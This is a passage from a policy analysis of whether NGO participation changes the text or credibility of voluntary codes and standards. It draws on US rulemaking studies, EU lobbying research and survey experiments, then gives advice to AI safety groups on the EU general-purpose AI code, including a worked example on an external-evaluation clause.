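Obligations with at least five commenters changed 69.0% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the rest. Much of this gap may exist because some rules both attract more comments and change more. Within the same rule, the odds of a change were 1.54 times as high for obligations with at least five commenters, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may have been no effect. Opposition did not clearly lead to more changes than support.

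Commenters addressed only 5.6% of the proposed obligations, and most changes were to obligations that nobody had addressed. Comparing drafts of a code can therefore be misleading, because drafters may make many changes that no participant requested.

Fan and Yao also found that organisations made up most of the commenters on 87% of the heavily discussed obligations that the EPA only edited, but on 57% of those it changed in substance. This result is tentative because the researchers inferred which commenters were organisations from the titles of comments. It also doesn't distinguish companies from NGOs.

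A 2026 study by Alexander Love tracked changes to binding text in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no responsive change about two-thirds of the time. A drafter's acknowledgement of an NGO is therefore poor evidence that the NGO changed the text. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments on AI rules, reviews earlier computational research and reports at best weak associations between what commenters request and what final rules contain.

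### When business loses in EU lawmaking

Studies of the EU are more encouraging for civil society. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, examined 112 disputed issues in 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. Commission officials placed 1,043 participants on scales from 0 to 100, along with the final outcome and the reversion point, meaning the result if no law had passed. The researchers calculated each participant's success as:

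success = |ideal position − reversion point| − |ideal position − outcome|

A positive score means the law brought policy closer to what the participant wanted. In a dispute over tyre noise, manufacturers wanted no new limits (0, also the reversion point), environmental groups wanted the strictest limits (100), and the outcome was about 75. The environmental groups therefore scored +75 and the manufacturers −75.

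| | Business | Citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Share that gained by more than 5 points | 39% | 65% |
| Share that lost by more than 5 points | 44% | 12% |
| Average score when groups disagreed strongly | −8.7 | 28.1 |
| Average score when they disagreed less | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Average score under the ordinary procedure, where Parliament shares the decision | −2.6 | 30.8 |
| Average score under other procedures, where Parliament is mainly consulted | 23.6 | 14.1 |

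Dür and colleagues attribute this to the Commission's interest in passing new regulation. Citizen groups usually want more regulation too, while business often defends the status quo. After controlling for other factors, they found that business was about as successful as citizen groups when conflict was low or Parliament had a limited role.

This result depends heavily on the reversion point, which here means having no law. The median business position was 27, the median outcome 50 and the median position of citizen groups 100. The outcome was closer to what business wanted, but compared with having no law, a group at 100 gained 50 points and a company at 27 gained only 4.

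Business also did better on the 39 issues where no citizen group lobbied. This suggests that citizen groups offset business lobbying, although they may have stayed away from issues business was likely to win anyway. The study measures success, which doesn't establish influence. Most of the proposals in its sample had been covered by newspapers, so it may miss business victories on proposals that drew less attention.

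Researchers disagree about what happens before the Commission makes a proposal. Stevens (2025, *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*) studied 56 issues using 185 interviews and 818 media articles. Citizen groups had more influence than business over what reached the agenda, but only when they attracted media attention. Stevens measured influence by preference attainment and by asking the groups themselves.

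Marcel Hanegraaff's research, described in the University of Amsterdam's *Multinationals have a major influence on the European political agenda*, instead found that multinational companies were especially influential at this stage. According to the university, companies have the most contacts, though these are better evidence of access than of influence. The disagreement matters because the first draft may settle much of a code's content.

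### MSI Integrity's review of 40 initiatives

MSI Integrity studied initiatives much more like the cases in the table. Its 2020 review of 40 international standard-setting bodies, including the RSPO and the FSC, drew on a decade of research, hundreds of interviews and more than 1,500 pages of procedures. Among the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98% included both industry and civil society. Only 13% included the people the standards were supposed to protect, such as workers or local communities.

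Civil society participation did not necessarily lead to strict standards. MSI Integrity found that, of eight prominent supply-chain initiatives, more than half encouraged or mentioned a living or fair wage, but only one required companies to pay a living wage within a fixed period. It argued that majority and consensus rules can favour the status quo because NGOs need companies' support for major reforms. Procedures also take time and money that NGOs often lack.

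Unequal representation may add to the problem. *The New Regulators MSI Database Report* (Kenan Institute for Ethics, 2018) found that 40% of the initiatives it surveyed had governing bodies on which one stakeholder group was over-represented, though that group could be civil society as well as industry.

The review shows that standards are often weak even when NGOs participate, but it has no estimate of what companies would have written alone. Some of the weak clauses on wages might not exist without NGOs. The wage example also fits the pattern in the eight cases, in which companies accept a principle more easily than a deadline or a financial cost.

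### How far the findings apply to voluntary codes

The encouraging results from EU lawmaking probably overstate what NGOs can expect from codes. Dür and colleagues found that Parliament's involvement gave citizen groups an advantage, but Parliament has no vote on the codes under the AI Act. Drafting a code also gets less media coverage than passing a major law, and business does better when few others are paying attention.

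Companies can also refuse to sign a code, which gives its drafters a reason to make concessions that a legislature wouldn't need to make.

The rules that apply if no text is agreed can differ too. Even a weak law is a gain for citizen groups when the alternative is little or no regulation. But the AI Act applies with or without a code, so a code that interprets it too leniently could leave civil society worse off than having no code.

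The US studies are closer to the AI codes in how people took part, but courts can overturn a US rule if the agency ignores important comments. Drafters of codes rarely face this risk, so they may find it easier to disregard NGOs. The findings about resources are more likely to apply to codes, since detailed comments take expert staff and time in either case.

### The limits of eight cases

Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of votes, laws, pressure and allies, especially because several of these often changed together. The cases are also not fully independent, because the Commission was involved in four of them and its interest in getting companies to sign may have shaped all four texts.

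NGOs also choose which processes to join and when to leave. Participation will look more effective than it is if they join where they expect concessions, and less effective if they concentrate on the industries that resist most. Fan and Yao face a similar problem because organisations and individuals tend to comment on different rules.

Nobody can observe the text that drafters would have written without civil society. Even the RSPO draft that left out the consent requirement doesn't prove what the final text would have been, because growers or staff might have restored the clause without being asked.

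Many of the accounts come from NGOs, companies and standards bodies with an interest in the result, so minutes, named proposals and successive drafts deserve more weight than any participant's overall verdict.

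## Whether NGO participation makes a code more credible

NGOs may lend legitimacy to a code without changing its text. This is true only if their participation makes people more willing to accept a code, even when the text is weak. Researchers have tested similar ideas in survey experiments, which give randomly assigned groups different descriptions of how a decision was made. These experiments concern climate talks, parliaments and environmental policy, so they apply to industry codes only by analogy.

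### How people react to who took part

In *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, Bernauer and Gampfer (2013) studied the UN climate negotiations with participants recruited online. In one experiment, some people saw a national delegation of only government officials, while others saw one that also included an environmental NGO, a scientific institution and a business association. Gampfer (2013) reports in *More Democratic Legitimacy through Civil Society Involvement in the UNFCCC Negotiations?* that the two groups gave almost the same ratings for how transparent, representative and effective the talks would be.

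A change in who took part had a much larger effect. Ratings fell sharply when people who had seen the mixed delegation learned that only officials would attend in future, and rose substantially when people learned that outside groups would join. People may hardly notice NGOs on a list of participants but react strongly to news that NGOs have joined or been excluded.

Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision-making*, found a clearer effect of participation itself. They showed 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 company leaders a made-up newspaper article about an EU agency's plan to require organic packaging for all food. The article's five versions differed in whom the agency had consulted. The table gives acceptance of the procedure on a scale from 0 to 1.

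| Who was consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A committee of citizen groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Anyone who wished to comment | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| A committee of both kinds of group | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Citizens rated a committee of business groups no better than no consultation. They preferred a mixed committee even to a consultation open to anyone. The results for company leaders are less certain because only 4.4% of those invited took part in the study.

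However, consultation had no direct effect on whether people accepted the packaging rule. Citizens' average acceptance was about 0.71 regardless of whom the agency had consulted. People who thought well of the procedure accepted the rule more readily, especially if they were right-wing, but they may have approved of the procedure because they liked the rule.

In *Governance Reforms and Public Acceptance of Regulatory Decisions*, Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues are more optimistic that a good procedure can win people over. They surveyed about 9,000 people in six EU countries about glyphosate, a controversial weedkiller, and found that people were more willing to accept a decision they disagreed with if it came from a procedure they strongly supported. The procedures differed in matters such as scientific evidence and monitoring, but none of the differences concerned NGOs.

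The effect on credibility also seems to depend on the subject. Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* reports that information about procedures and performance changed people's confidence in economic institutions but not in the UN's climate body. People may trust the climate body because they support its cause. If so, participation should add more credibility to codes whose aims people dispute.

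### Whether participation makes up for a weak text

Rasmussen and Reher (2022) surveyed about 3,000 people in each of the UK, the US and Germany for *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*. Participants read about a parliament deciding on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars or limits on sugar in drinks. The descriptions varied in whether the parliament had invited business groups and NGOs to a hearing, and in whose wishes the decision met.

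People then rated how fair and democratic the process was, and whether it had considered all relevant views. They gave the highest ratings to a balanced hearing followed by a decision that suited both sides. The table shows how far below this other combinations of hearing and decision scored on a five-point scale, based on calculations from the study's estimates.

| Who was invited | Whose wishes the decision met | Difference from the best case |
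|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally | Business only | −0.23 |
| Mostly business | Business only | −0.85 |
| Neither side | Both | −0.98 |
| Neither side | Business only | −1.25 |

Even when only business got its way, a balanced hearing raised the rating by about one point compared with no hearing. People also rated the process higher when it heard both sides and the NGOs lost than when it satisfied both sides without consulting either. This is good evidence for the legitimation account, because NGOs improved the reputation of a process that gave them nothing. But the questions were about the process, so a high rating doesn't mean people liked the decision.

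Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021), in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*, tested the strictness of the rules more directly. They asked 1,941 Swiss voters to choose between pairs of policies for reducing pesticide use or climate-damaging investments. The policies shared the same government target but differed in who chose the measures, whether companies reported publicly, who checked the reports, and when binding law would follow if companies missed the target.

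People chose policies designed by companies alone 32% of the time, compared with 52% when companies and NGOs designed the policy together and 65% when parliament also took part. Adding NGOs therefore raised the share by 20 percentage points. A threat of binding law by 2025 raised it by 18 points compared with no threat, and public reporting raised it by 13 points compared with confidential reports. A policy that gained NGOs but lost its legal threat would have been about as popular as before. Kolcava and colleagues also conclude that an inclusive process can compensate for weaker rules.

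The descriptions included the weaker terms, so the participants knew what they were giving up. Someone who hears only that NGOs helped to write a code doesn't know whether its clauses are weak. NGO participation could therefore help a weak code more in practice than it did in the experiment. But most people never hear of a particular code, so its reputation among officials, journalists and buyers may matter more than public opinion.

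Participation may also protect politicians from blame. In a second experiment by Kolcava and colleagues, some people read that parliament had adopted a policy proposed by a commission of business and NGO representatives. They were about five percentage points less likely to name parliament among those most responsible for the result. The effect is small, but it gives officials a reason to invite NGOs even if they don't intend to adopt the NGOs' suggestions.

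### How organisers talk about participation

Organisers can mention participation as a fact about the process or use it as a reason to trust the text. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) described the code as the work of 13 independent experts "with input from over 1,000 stakeholders", including civil society organisations. This is factual and reasonable to say in an announcement, but the total includes companies, which greatly outnumbered civil society organisations, and doesn't show whose comments the experts adopted. CADE's *Europe finalizes AI Code of Practice to guide compliance with AI Law* (2025) repeated the figure and called the code a "landmark document".

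During the drafting, the European Commission called the process "inclusive and transparent" on its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. The same page mentioned separate workshops for model providers, so "inclusive" did not mean equal access.

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen cited stakeholder participation when recommending the code's content. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," she said, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, and she invited all model providers to sign. Her conclusion doesn't follow, because the code couldn't meet the needs of both the companies that wanted discrimination off the list of named risks and the NGOs that wanted it back on. However, Virkkunen was addressing the providers and may have been thinking mainly of their needs.

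Some participants vouch for a code themselves. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies and civil society, took part in all four working groups. Its paper *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* also cites nearly 1,000 stakeholders, but it gives reasons that readers can check. Partnership on AI welcomes the rules on external evaluation and the wider range of risks, and asks for better legal protection for evaluators and more guidance on what companies should publish. It also says the final code reflects most of its recommendations. Its endorsement is therefore better informed than one based on a headcount, but a group that got most of what it wanted may overestimate how well the drafters listened to others.

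The RSPO used both kinds of argument in its March 2021 response to a critical Greenpeace report. RSPO (2021) defended its standard by pointing to the ban on deforestation and to a favourable comparison by IUCN Netherlands. It also said its rules ensured that "all voices are fairly represented", and called its process "unquestionably fair and transparent". The second argument is relevant to the charge that one part of the industry dominates decisions, which the RSPO denied, but not to criticism of what happens in forests. The RSPO also claimed to reach all decisions by consensus, although growers had lost a vote on the 2013 standard.

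One consumer association defended Italy's telemarketing code in a similar way. But the complaint about the code is that it does little about callers who break the law, and that could be true even though consumer groups helped write it.

### Whether rejection removes the credibility

NGOs that publicly reject a code may influence public opinion more than its organisers do. *Elite communication and the popular legitimacy of international organizations* (2020) reports an experiment with almost 10,000 people in three countries. Messages from governments and civil society groups changed people's views of international organisations more than messages from the organisations themselves. Bernauer and Gampfer's results also support this, since their participants gave lower ratings when they learned that outside groups would lose their places, although those groups had not left in protest.

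Both findings depend on people hearing the news. Press summaries of the US facial recognition code mentioned the 2015 walkout by nine groups that had supplied much of the opposition to industry in the talks. But after Reporters Without Borders left the drafting of the general-purpose AI code, the Commission could still cite over 1,000 stakeholders, a total that one departure hardly affects.

There is less evidence that rejection by NGOs stops companies from using a code. The US mobile app code attracted few companies even though some consumer groups had stayed to the end. Most leading AI developers signed the general-purpose AI code despite criticism from NGOs, probably because signing made it easier to comply with the AI Act. Companies seem to care more about a code's legal benefits than about NGO approval.

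It is also unclear whether rejecting a code leads to stricter rules later. Neither the US walkout nor the Sounding Board's 2018 opinion can be shown to have had that effect. Still, Kolcava and colleagues cite earlier research in which voluntary action by companies reduced public support for stricter regulation. If a respected but weak code has the same effect, NGOs that publicly reject it could help maintain public support for a law.

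Organisers may find it hard to win critics back once a dispute has become public. Zeitlin and colleagues give the example of a proposed trade agreement between the EU and the US. The Commission made major concessions on the agreement's content and the openness of the talks, but did not satisfy opponents who had already mobilised.

### When trust in the process is reasonable

People can have good reason to see a code as more legitimate when NGOs help write it. Few people can judge for themselves whether a clause on forest carbon or AI evaluation is strict enough, so it is sensible to ask whether someone with expertise and no financial interest in a weak rule has examined it. NGOs can also tell the public when drafters ignore a serious problem.

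The public's preferences seem to follow this reasoning to some extent. Rasmussen and Reher found that people objected more to hearings dominated by business than to those dominated by NGOs. The difference was large among people who thought business groups were much richer and less representative of society than NGOs, and it nearly disappeared among those who thought the two sides were similar in these respects. This suggests people were judging the balance of the process and were not simply reassured by the presence of NGOs.

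A code that nobody trusts may also do little good. In *Public Opinion and the Legitimacy of Global Private Environmental Governance*, Neuner argues that public opposition can severely limit the effectiveness of private standard-setters such as the FSC. A certification label is worth less to a company whose customers don't believe it. NGOs can therefore help a strong standard spread by endorsing it, even if they didn't change its wording.

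### A test for deserved legitimacy

Readers can test a claim about participation by asking whether the organisers could have made it even if they had ignored every comment from NGOs. They could still have said that over 1,000 stakeholders gave input, so that number is no reason to trust the text. A burdensome clause that NGOs had requested, or support for the final version from informed NGOs, is better evidence because the organisers could not have pointed to either if they had ignored the comments. The table applies this test to four codes.

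| Code | Evidence that NGOs were heard | Their view of the final text | Trust earned through participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian telemarketing code | Some proposals adopted, but their authors are unknown | Divided | Little |
| EU disinformation code, 2018 | A few requests adopted, mostly cheap ones | The advisory board rejected it unanimously | Almost none |
| Palm oil standard, 2018 | A rule to halt deforestation, close to what NGOs had requested | NGO members joined a unanimous vote | A good deal on forests |
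| General-purpose AI code | Stricter external evaluation, with notes on the disagreement | Mixed | Some on evaluation, little on discrimination |

NGO participation can add credibility to some clauses of a code and not others. In the AI code, NGOs' support for the rule on external evaluation is a reason to trust that rule, but not a reason for more confidence in the clauses they opposed.

NGOs can make a code more credible without changing it. If they had the time and expertise to examine a strong first draft and were free to reject it, their endorsement is useful evidence of the code's quality. An endorsement is weaker evidence if the group depends on the organisers for money or access, or if it saw only an early version.

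The test can also underrate a process in which NGOs prevented a worse text, because such influence often leaves no record. Organisers could make it visible by publishing the industry demands they rejected and explaining why.

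## What the evidence implies for AI safety organisations

An AI safety group that helps draft a code uses staff time that it could devote to research or legislation, and may lend credibility to a text it barely changes. The eight cases offer some guidance on when joining is worthwhile and how to do it, though the guidance is firmer on some choices than on others.

### Whether to join

Before joining the drafting of a code, a group should find out who writes the text, who can block it and what law applies if the process fails. Joining is most promising when the drafters don't work for the companies, or when someone who can block the text shares the group's aims. Independent experts wrote the EU's code for general-purpose AI and made external evaluation stricter over providers' objections. The companies that wrote the 2018 disinformation code rejected most of the burdensome requests from their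 advisory board.

AI safety organisations have reason to pay attention to a voluntary code even when a binding law applies, because the code can affect how officials enforce the law. The European Commission says in its *General FAQ* (2025) that, for companies adhering to the general-purpose AI code, it will focus enforcement on whether they keep to it. A weak clause could therefore limit what officials check at most of the leading developers.

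Independent drafters do not guarantee a strict text. The experts drafting the labelling code loosened many of the additional safeguards, so the advice is only moderately firm. A group can test a process with fairly little effort by commenting on one draft and checking how its points are handled in the next.

### Civil society in European AI standards

Whether to join a standards body is harder to judge. In 2021 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Its experts draft a standard, anyone can comment during a public enquiry, and national standards bodies then vote. If the Commission approves the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the AI Act that the standard covers.

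Civil society has a real presence on the committee. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and that the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on standards of all kinds, and ETUC €366,000. The Commission also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts, but this combined figure doesn't show how many came from NGOs.

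Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the committee's minutes and the experts' affiliations made public, and rules on balance and conflicts of interest like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission replied that such conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. This is a good reason to let company engineers take part, but not to keep their affiliations secret.

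The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The complaint took 16 months and produced suggestions but no new rules.

The committee's working drafts are confidential, so outsiders can't compare them. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details to their national standards body. The best-documented decision on substance was the Commission's finding that an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, was unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management rules, partly because its concept of risk differed from the Act's. As with the GDPR codes, the authority that can reject a text may matter more than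 the NGOs that help write it.

For most AI safety groups, the committee is probably a lower priority than the general-purpose AI code. The Commission asked it for standards on high-risk systems, such as those used in education and the courts, not on the most capable models. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that lawmakers have delayed the rules these standards support until December 2027 or August 2028, so there is still time to influence the standards. The counterargument is that few people have the skills to write standards, so one good engineer could have an unusually large effect. This is hard to check because the drafts are confidential, so the advice is tentative.

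A group could instead try to change how standards bodies work. ANEC and BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) proposed amending the EU's standardisation law, including its rules on civil society participation. The Commission has now proposed replacing that law. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) lists new requirements on transparency and inclusivity among the proposal's main parts.

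### What to ask for

An AI safety group should send drafters finished wording that states who must do what, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. Advocates at ICANN won a promise to respect human rights, but the phrase "as required by applicable law" meant it had little legal effect.

Vague wording also leaves decisions to whoever interprets it later. The European Commission's report on one part of the general-purpose AI code, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026), gives companies a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for risk among their staff. It covers in less depth the duty to promote a "healthy risk culture", which is where the code now mentions retaliation against whistleblowers. A plain promise not to retaliate would have needed less interpretation.

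There is a reasonable case for starting with principles, because companies accept them more readily and a group can cite them in later disputes. ICANN's clause has at least kept discussion of human rights impact assessments going. A small group should accept a principle if offered one, but spend most of its effort on verification and consequences. The advice to supply exact wording is fairly firm, but the advice to put verification first is less so, because companies resist strict clauses most and may abandon them later.

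### When to act

The best time to get a subject into a code is probably before the first draft. Loss of control was in the first draft of the general-purpose AI code and stayed in every later version, whoever put it there.

The next opportunity is the review of that code, which the Commission says it will carry out at least every two years, so by the summer of 2027. According to its FAQ, the Commission will share any changes with signatories and invite them to sign the new text. The FAQ doesn't mention a role for civil society in the review. Signatories also meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office. In July 2026 they discussed there how to carry out safety measures (CADE, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, 2026).

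NGOs have seats on the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that in November the forum's members elected two co-chairs, one to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views. The non-commercial co-chair is Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe, which had criticised the third draft of the code. The forum gives such critics regular contact with officials, though it has no vote on the code.

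A safety group could therefore send the AI Office proposed amendments early in 2027, before officials decide which clauses to reopen. It should also keep some staff time for the last round, since the palm oil standard regained its consent requirement late in the process. Early work may be wasted, because nobody yet knows which clauses will be in dispute. Early influence also leaves few records, so the advice to start early is plausible but hard to prove.

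### Working with rights groups

Safety and rights groups can compete over which risks a code covers. In the general-purpose AI code, for example, the drafters kept loss of control as a mandatory risk for companies to assess but made discrimination optional. A safety group could have welcomed this, since a company with fewer risks to assess might assess each one more thoroughly.

Funding may add to the rivalry. Disha Verma, a researcher interviewed for CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance*, said that India has plenty of money for work on safety institutes and guardrails, but that when researchers ask whether the police or welfare services should use AI at all, "people cut you out". This is one person's experience in one country, but it helps explain why rights groups may distrust better-funded safety groups.

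The case for an alliance between AI safety groups and rights groups is moderately strong. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work on advanced AI, signed the rights groups' letter in March 2025, and risks to fundamental rights partly returned to the code. However, lawmakers had also intervened. Brando Benifei, an MEP who had negotiated the AI Act, told IAPP that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. The two kinds of group should at least agree on the clauses that both need, such as external evaluation, publication and whistleblower protection. They could also promise not to offer to drop each other's risks from a code as a concession.

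One risk of a broad coalition is that drafters can satisfy it by granting only its least demanding request. Members can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance which clause matters most.

### Keeping up outside pressure

Groups that join a process should keep pressing companies from outside, or work with others who do. Demands from large buyers probably did more than NGO votes to bring about the palm oil standard's ban on deforestation. Governments and large firms that buy AI services could make similar demands, for example by asking for an independent evaluation before they sign a contract.

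Complaining to a watchdog takes fewer resources than campaigning. The Ombudswoman examined possible gaps between the AI Act and the general-purpose AI code, including on energy use, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. She closed that inquiry in October 2026 by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). A complaint can keep an issue open after the drafters have finished, although the Ombudswoman can't order the Commission to change the code.

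Groups can also now send evidence to the regulator, the AI Office, if they find a company ignoring its own safety framework. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The main risk is that a group will lose access if it criticises publicly. This does not always happen. The ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF were all members of the Partnership on AI while they led or supported campaigns to ban facial recognition. The advice to keep up outside pressure is among the firmest here, though it rests mainly on the palm oil case.

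### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

The digital rights group Access Now instead resigned from the Partnership on AI on 13 October 2020, about a year after joining. Large technology companies had founded the partnership in 2016, but by 2020 more than half of its 100 or so members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

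In its resignation letter, Access Now wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the partnership. It had not found that membership changed companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and saw that the partnership would not support one.

Terah Lyons, the partnership's director, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the partnership's programmes had been running for only two years. Lyons pointed to companies' participation in a deepfake-detection contest and internal changes at some firms, but declined to name the firms. On facial recognition, Lyons said the partnership decides case by case where taking a position would have the most effect.

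Two years is a short time to change large companies. However, joining a contest doesn't show that a company changed its products, and nobody can check changes at unnamed firms. The partnership was able to oppose a technology, as it had done with algorithms that help courts decide whom to detain before trial. Facial recognition was more awkward because two members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known companies selling it. Both paused sales to US police in June 2020, during mass protests, which suggests that outside pressure had more effect than the partnership.

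Access Now's resignation had little visible effect on Partnership on AI, which gained 13 partners in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. The partnership has also formed a European committee, with members from companies and civil society, to advise on its work on the EU code. A safety group that wants to discuss how companies carry out a particular measure might find this useful, but one that wants a ban would probably reach the same conclusion as Access Now.

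### When to leave

A group has good reason to leave when the other participants have rejected its most important demand, organisers are using its name to defend the result, and it has a better use for its time. The privacy groups that left the US facial recognition talks met most of these conditions, since industry had refused even the narrowest rule on consent and the groups could seek legislation in some states.

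Leaving rarely improves a code's text, as the facial recognition walkout and Greenpeace International's exit from the FSC suggest. Groups that stay may still save a clause, as NGOs seem to have done with the consent clause in the palm oil standard. The evidence therefore supports firm advice only about credibility. A group that leaves publicly and gives its reasons makes it harder for organisers to claim its support. It should set its conditions for staying before it joins, because staff who have spent a year on a text may find it hard to admit that the work has failed.

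### Scarce expertise and ties to AI companies

AI safety groups have knowledge that drafters need and often lack. In CIVICUS's survey of civil society organisations around the world, only 17% tried to influence how others develop, use or regulate AI, and about a third wanted to but did not. Respondents often blamed a lack of money and technical skills. A safety group that can explain how to test a model for dangerous capabilities can therefore do more than endorse a code. It can write the test, estimate its cost and answer the companies' claim that it is impractical.

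A small staff limits how much of this an organisation can do. One person can't follow four working groups, so the organisation might choose a single clause and leave the others to allies. Experts can also concede too much by fixing technical problems in a weak clause until it looks credible.

Ties to AI companies are a further difficulty. Safety researchers often move between non-profits and AI companies, and some of their funders have invested in those companies. For example, two authors of *Regulating AI Agents* work at The Future Society, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund helped pay for the article. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, was an early investor in Anthropic and DeepMind. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that industry's role in writing standards and codes could dilute the rules, so there is no sign that the money softened its conclusions. But readers can judge this only because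 the authors disclosed their funding.

The Commission chose the drafters of the general-purpose AI code partly because they lacked financial interests. Safety groups that comment on codes should publish their funders, their staff's recent employers and any shares staff still hold. Critics may use this information against them, but it would do more damage if a journalist found it first. No case tests this advice directly, so it rests on the general finding that people trust a group more when it has no stake in a weak rule.

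### Codes or legislation

Three US states have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The table shows their status in December 2026, based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | Status | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
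| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; registration is open | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws contain some of what civil society lost in the EU's general-purpose AI code. California's, for example, has firmer duties to publish safety frameworks and protect whistleblowers. Companies also can't avoid these laws by declining to sign, as they can with the code.

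Legislation has its own weaknesses. A veto can undo years of work, and California's governor vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Fines may also be too small to matter. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue. The state laws also let companies decide much of what their frameworks contain, while the EU code names risks that every signatory with a highly capable model must assess.

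Where no binding law exists, a safety group should usually put legislation first. Research on EU lawmaking supports this, since citizen groups did better than business when an elected parliament shared the decision. Where a law already exists, as in the EU, the group should spend more of its time on the code and its enforcement. Confidence in this advice is moderate because the three laws show what legislation can achieve, but not how much safety groups contributed to it.

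### A worked example

Suppose that drafters invite a group with three staff to comment on this clause: "Signatories will make reasonable efforts to involve external evaluators, where appropriate, before releasing a model with systemic risk." The staff have three weeks, or 45 working days between them. They decide to spend ten of those days on the clause, ignore the rest of the code, and prepare the following requests. The numbers are illustrative.

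| Part of the clause | Request | Least it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Companies "will" obtain an external evaluation before release | The same |
| Exceptions | None | Similar models, if the code defines "similar" and the company sends its reasons to the regulator |
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the company beyond their fee | The same |
| Access | 30 working days, including a version without some safeguards | 15 working days |
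| Publication | A public summary by the evaluator, without security details | The full report to the regulator, and a public note of who tested what |
| No evaluator available | The company delays release | The company tells the regulator and treats the gap as an added risk |

Companies will probably object that there are too few qualified evaluators, so the group attaches a list of those it knows and an estimate of the cost. If it sells evaluations itself, it must disclose that it would profit from the clause. It also asks a rights group to submit the same wording, and in return supports that group's request to keep discrimination on the list of risks.

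The group publishes its requests and the names of its funders on the day it submits the requests, but keeps the last column private so that drafters don't treat it as an opening offer. It tells the organisers that they may cite it as a contributor to the code but not as a supporter.

The organisation also writes down what would make it leave. It will leave if a later draft lets companies decide whether to have an evaluation and the drafters won't reconsider, or if the organisers claim its support and refuse to correct this. It will not leave over a shorter testing period.

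The next draft replaces "reasonable efforts" with "will" but exempts "similar" models without defining the word. "Will" is stricter, but a company could call each new model similar to the last and never test any of them. This comes close to the group's first condition for leaving, but the group decides to stay for one more round because the drafters may not have noticed the gap. It uses its remaining days to write a definition under which a model is not similar if it is substantially more capable or has new tools, and sends this to the drafters, the regulator and interested lawmakers.

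If the drafters adopt the definition, the group publicly supports the clause and takes no position on the rest of the code. If they refuse, the group leaves, publishes both versions with an explanation of how they differ, and offers its wording to legislators.
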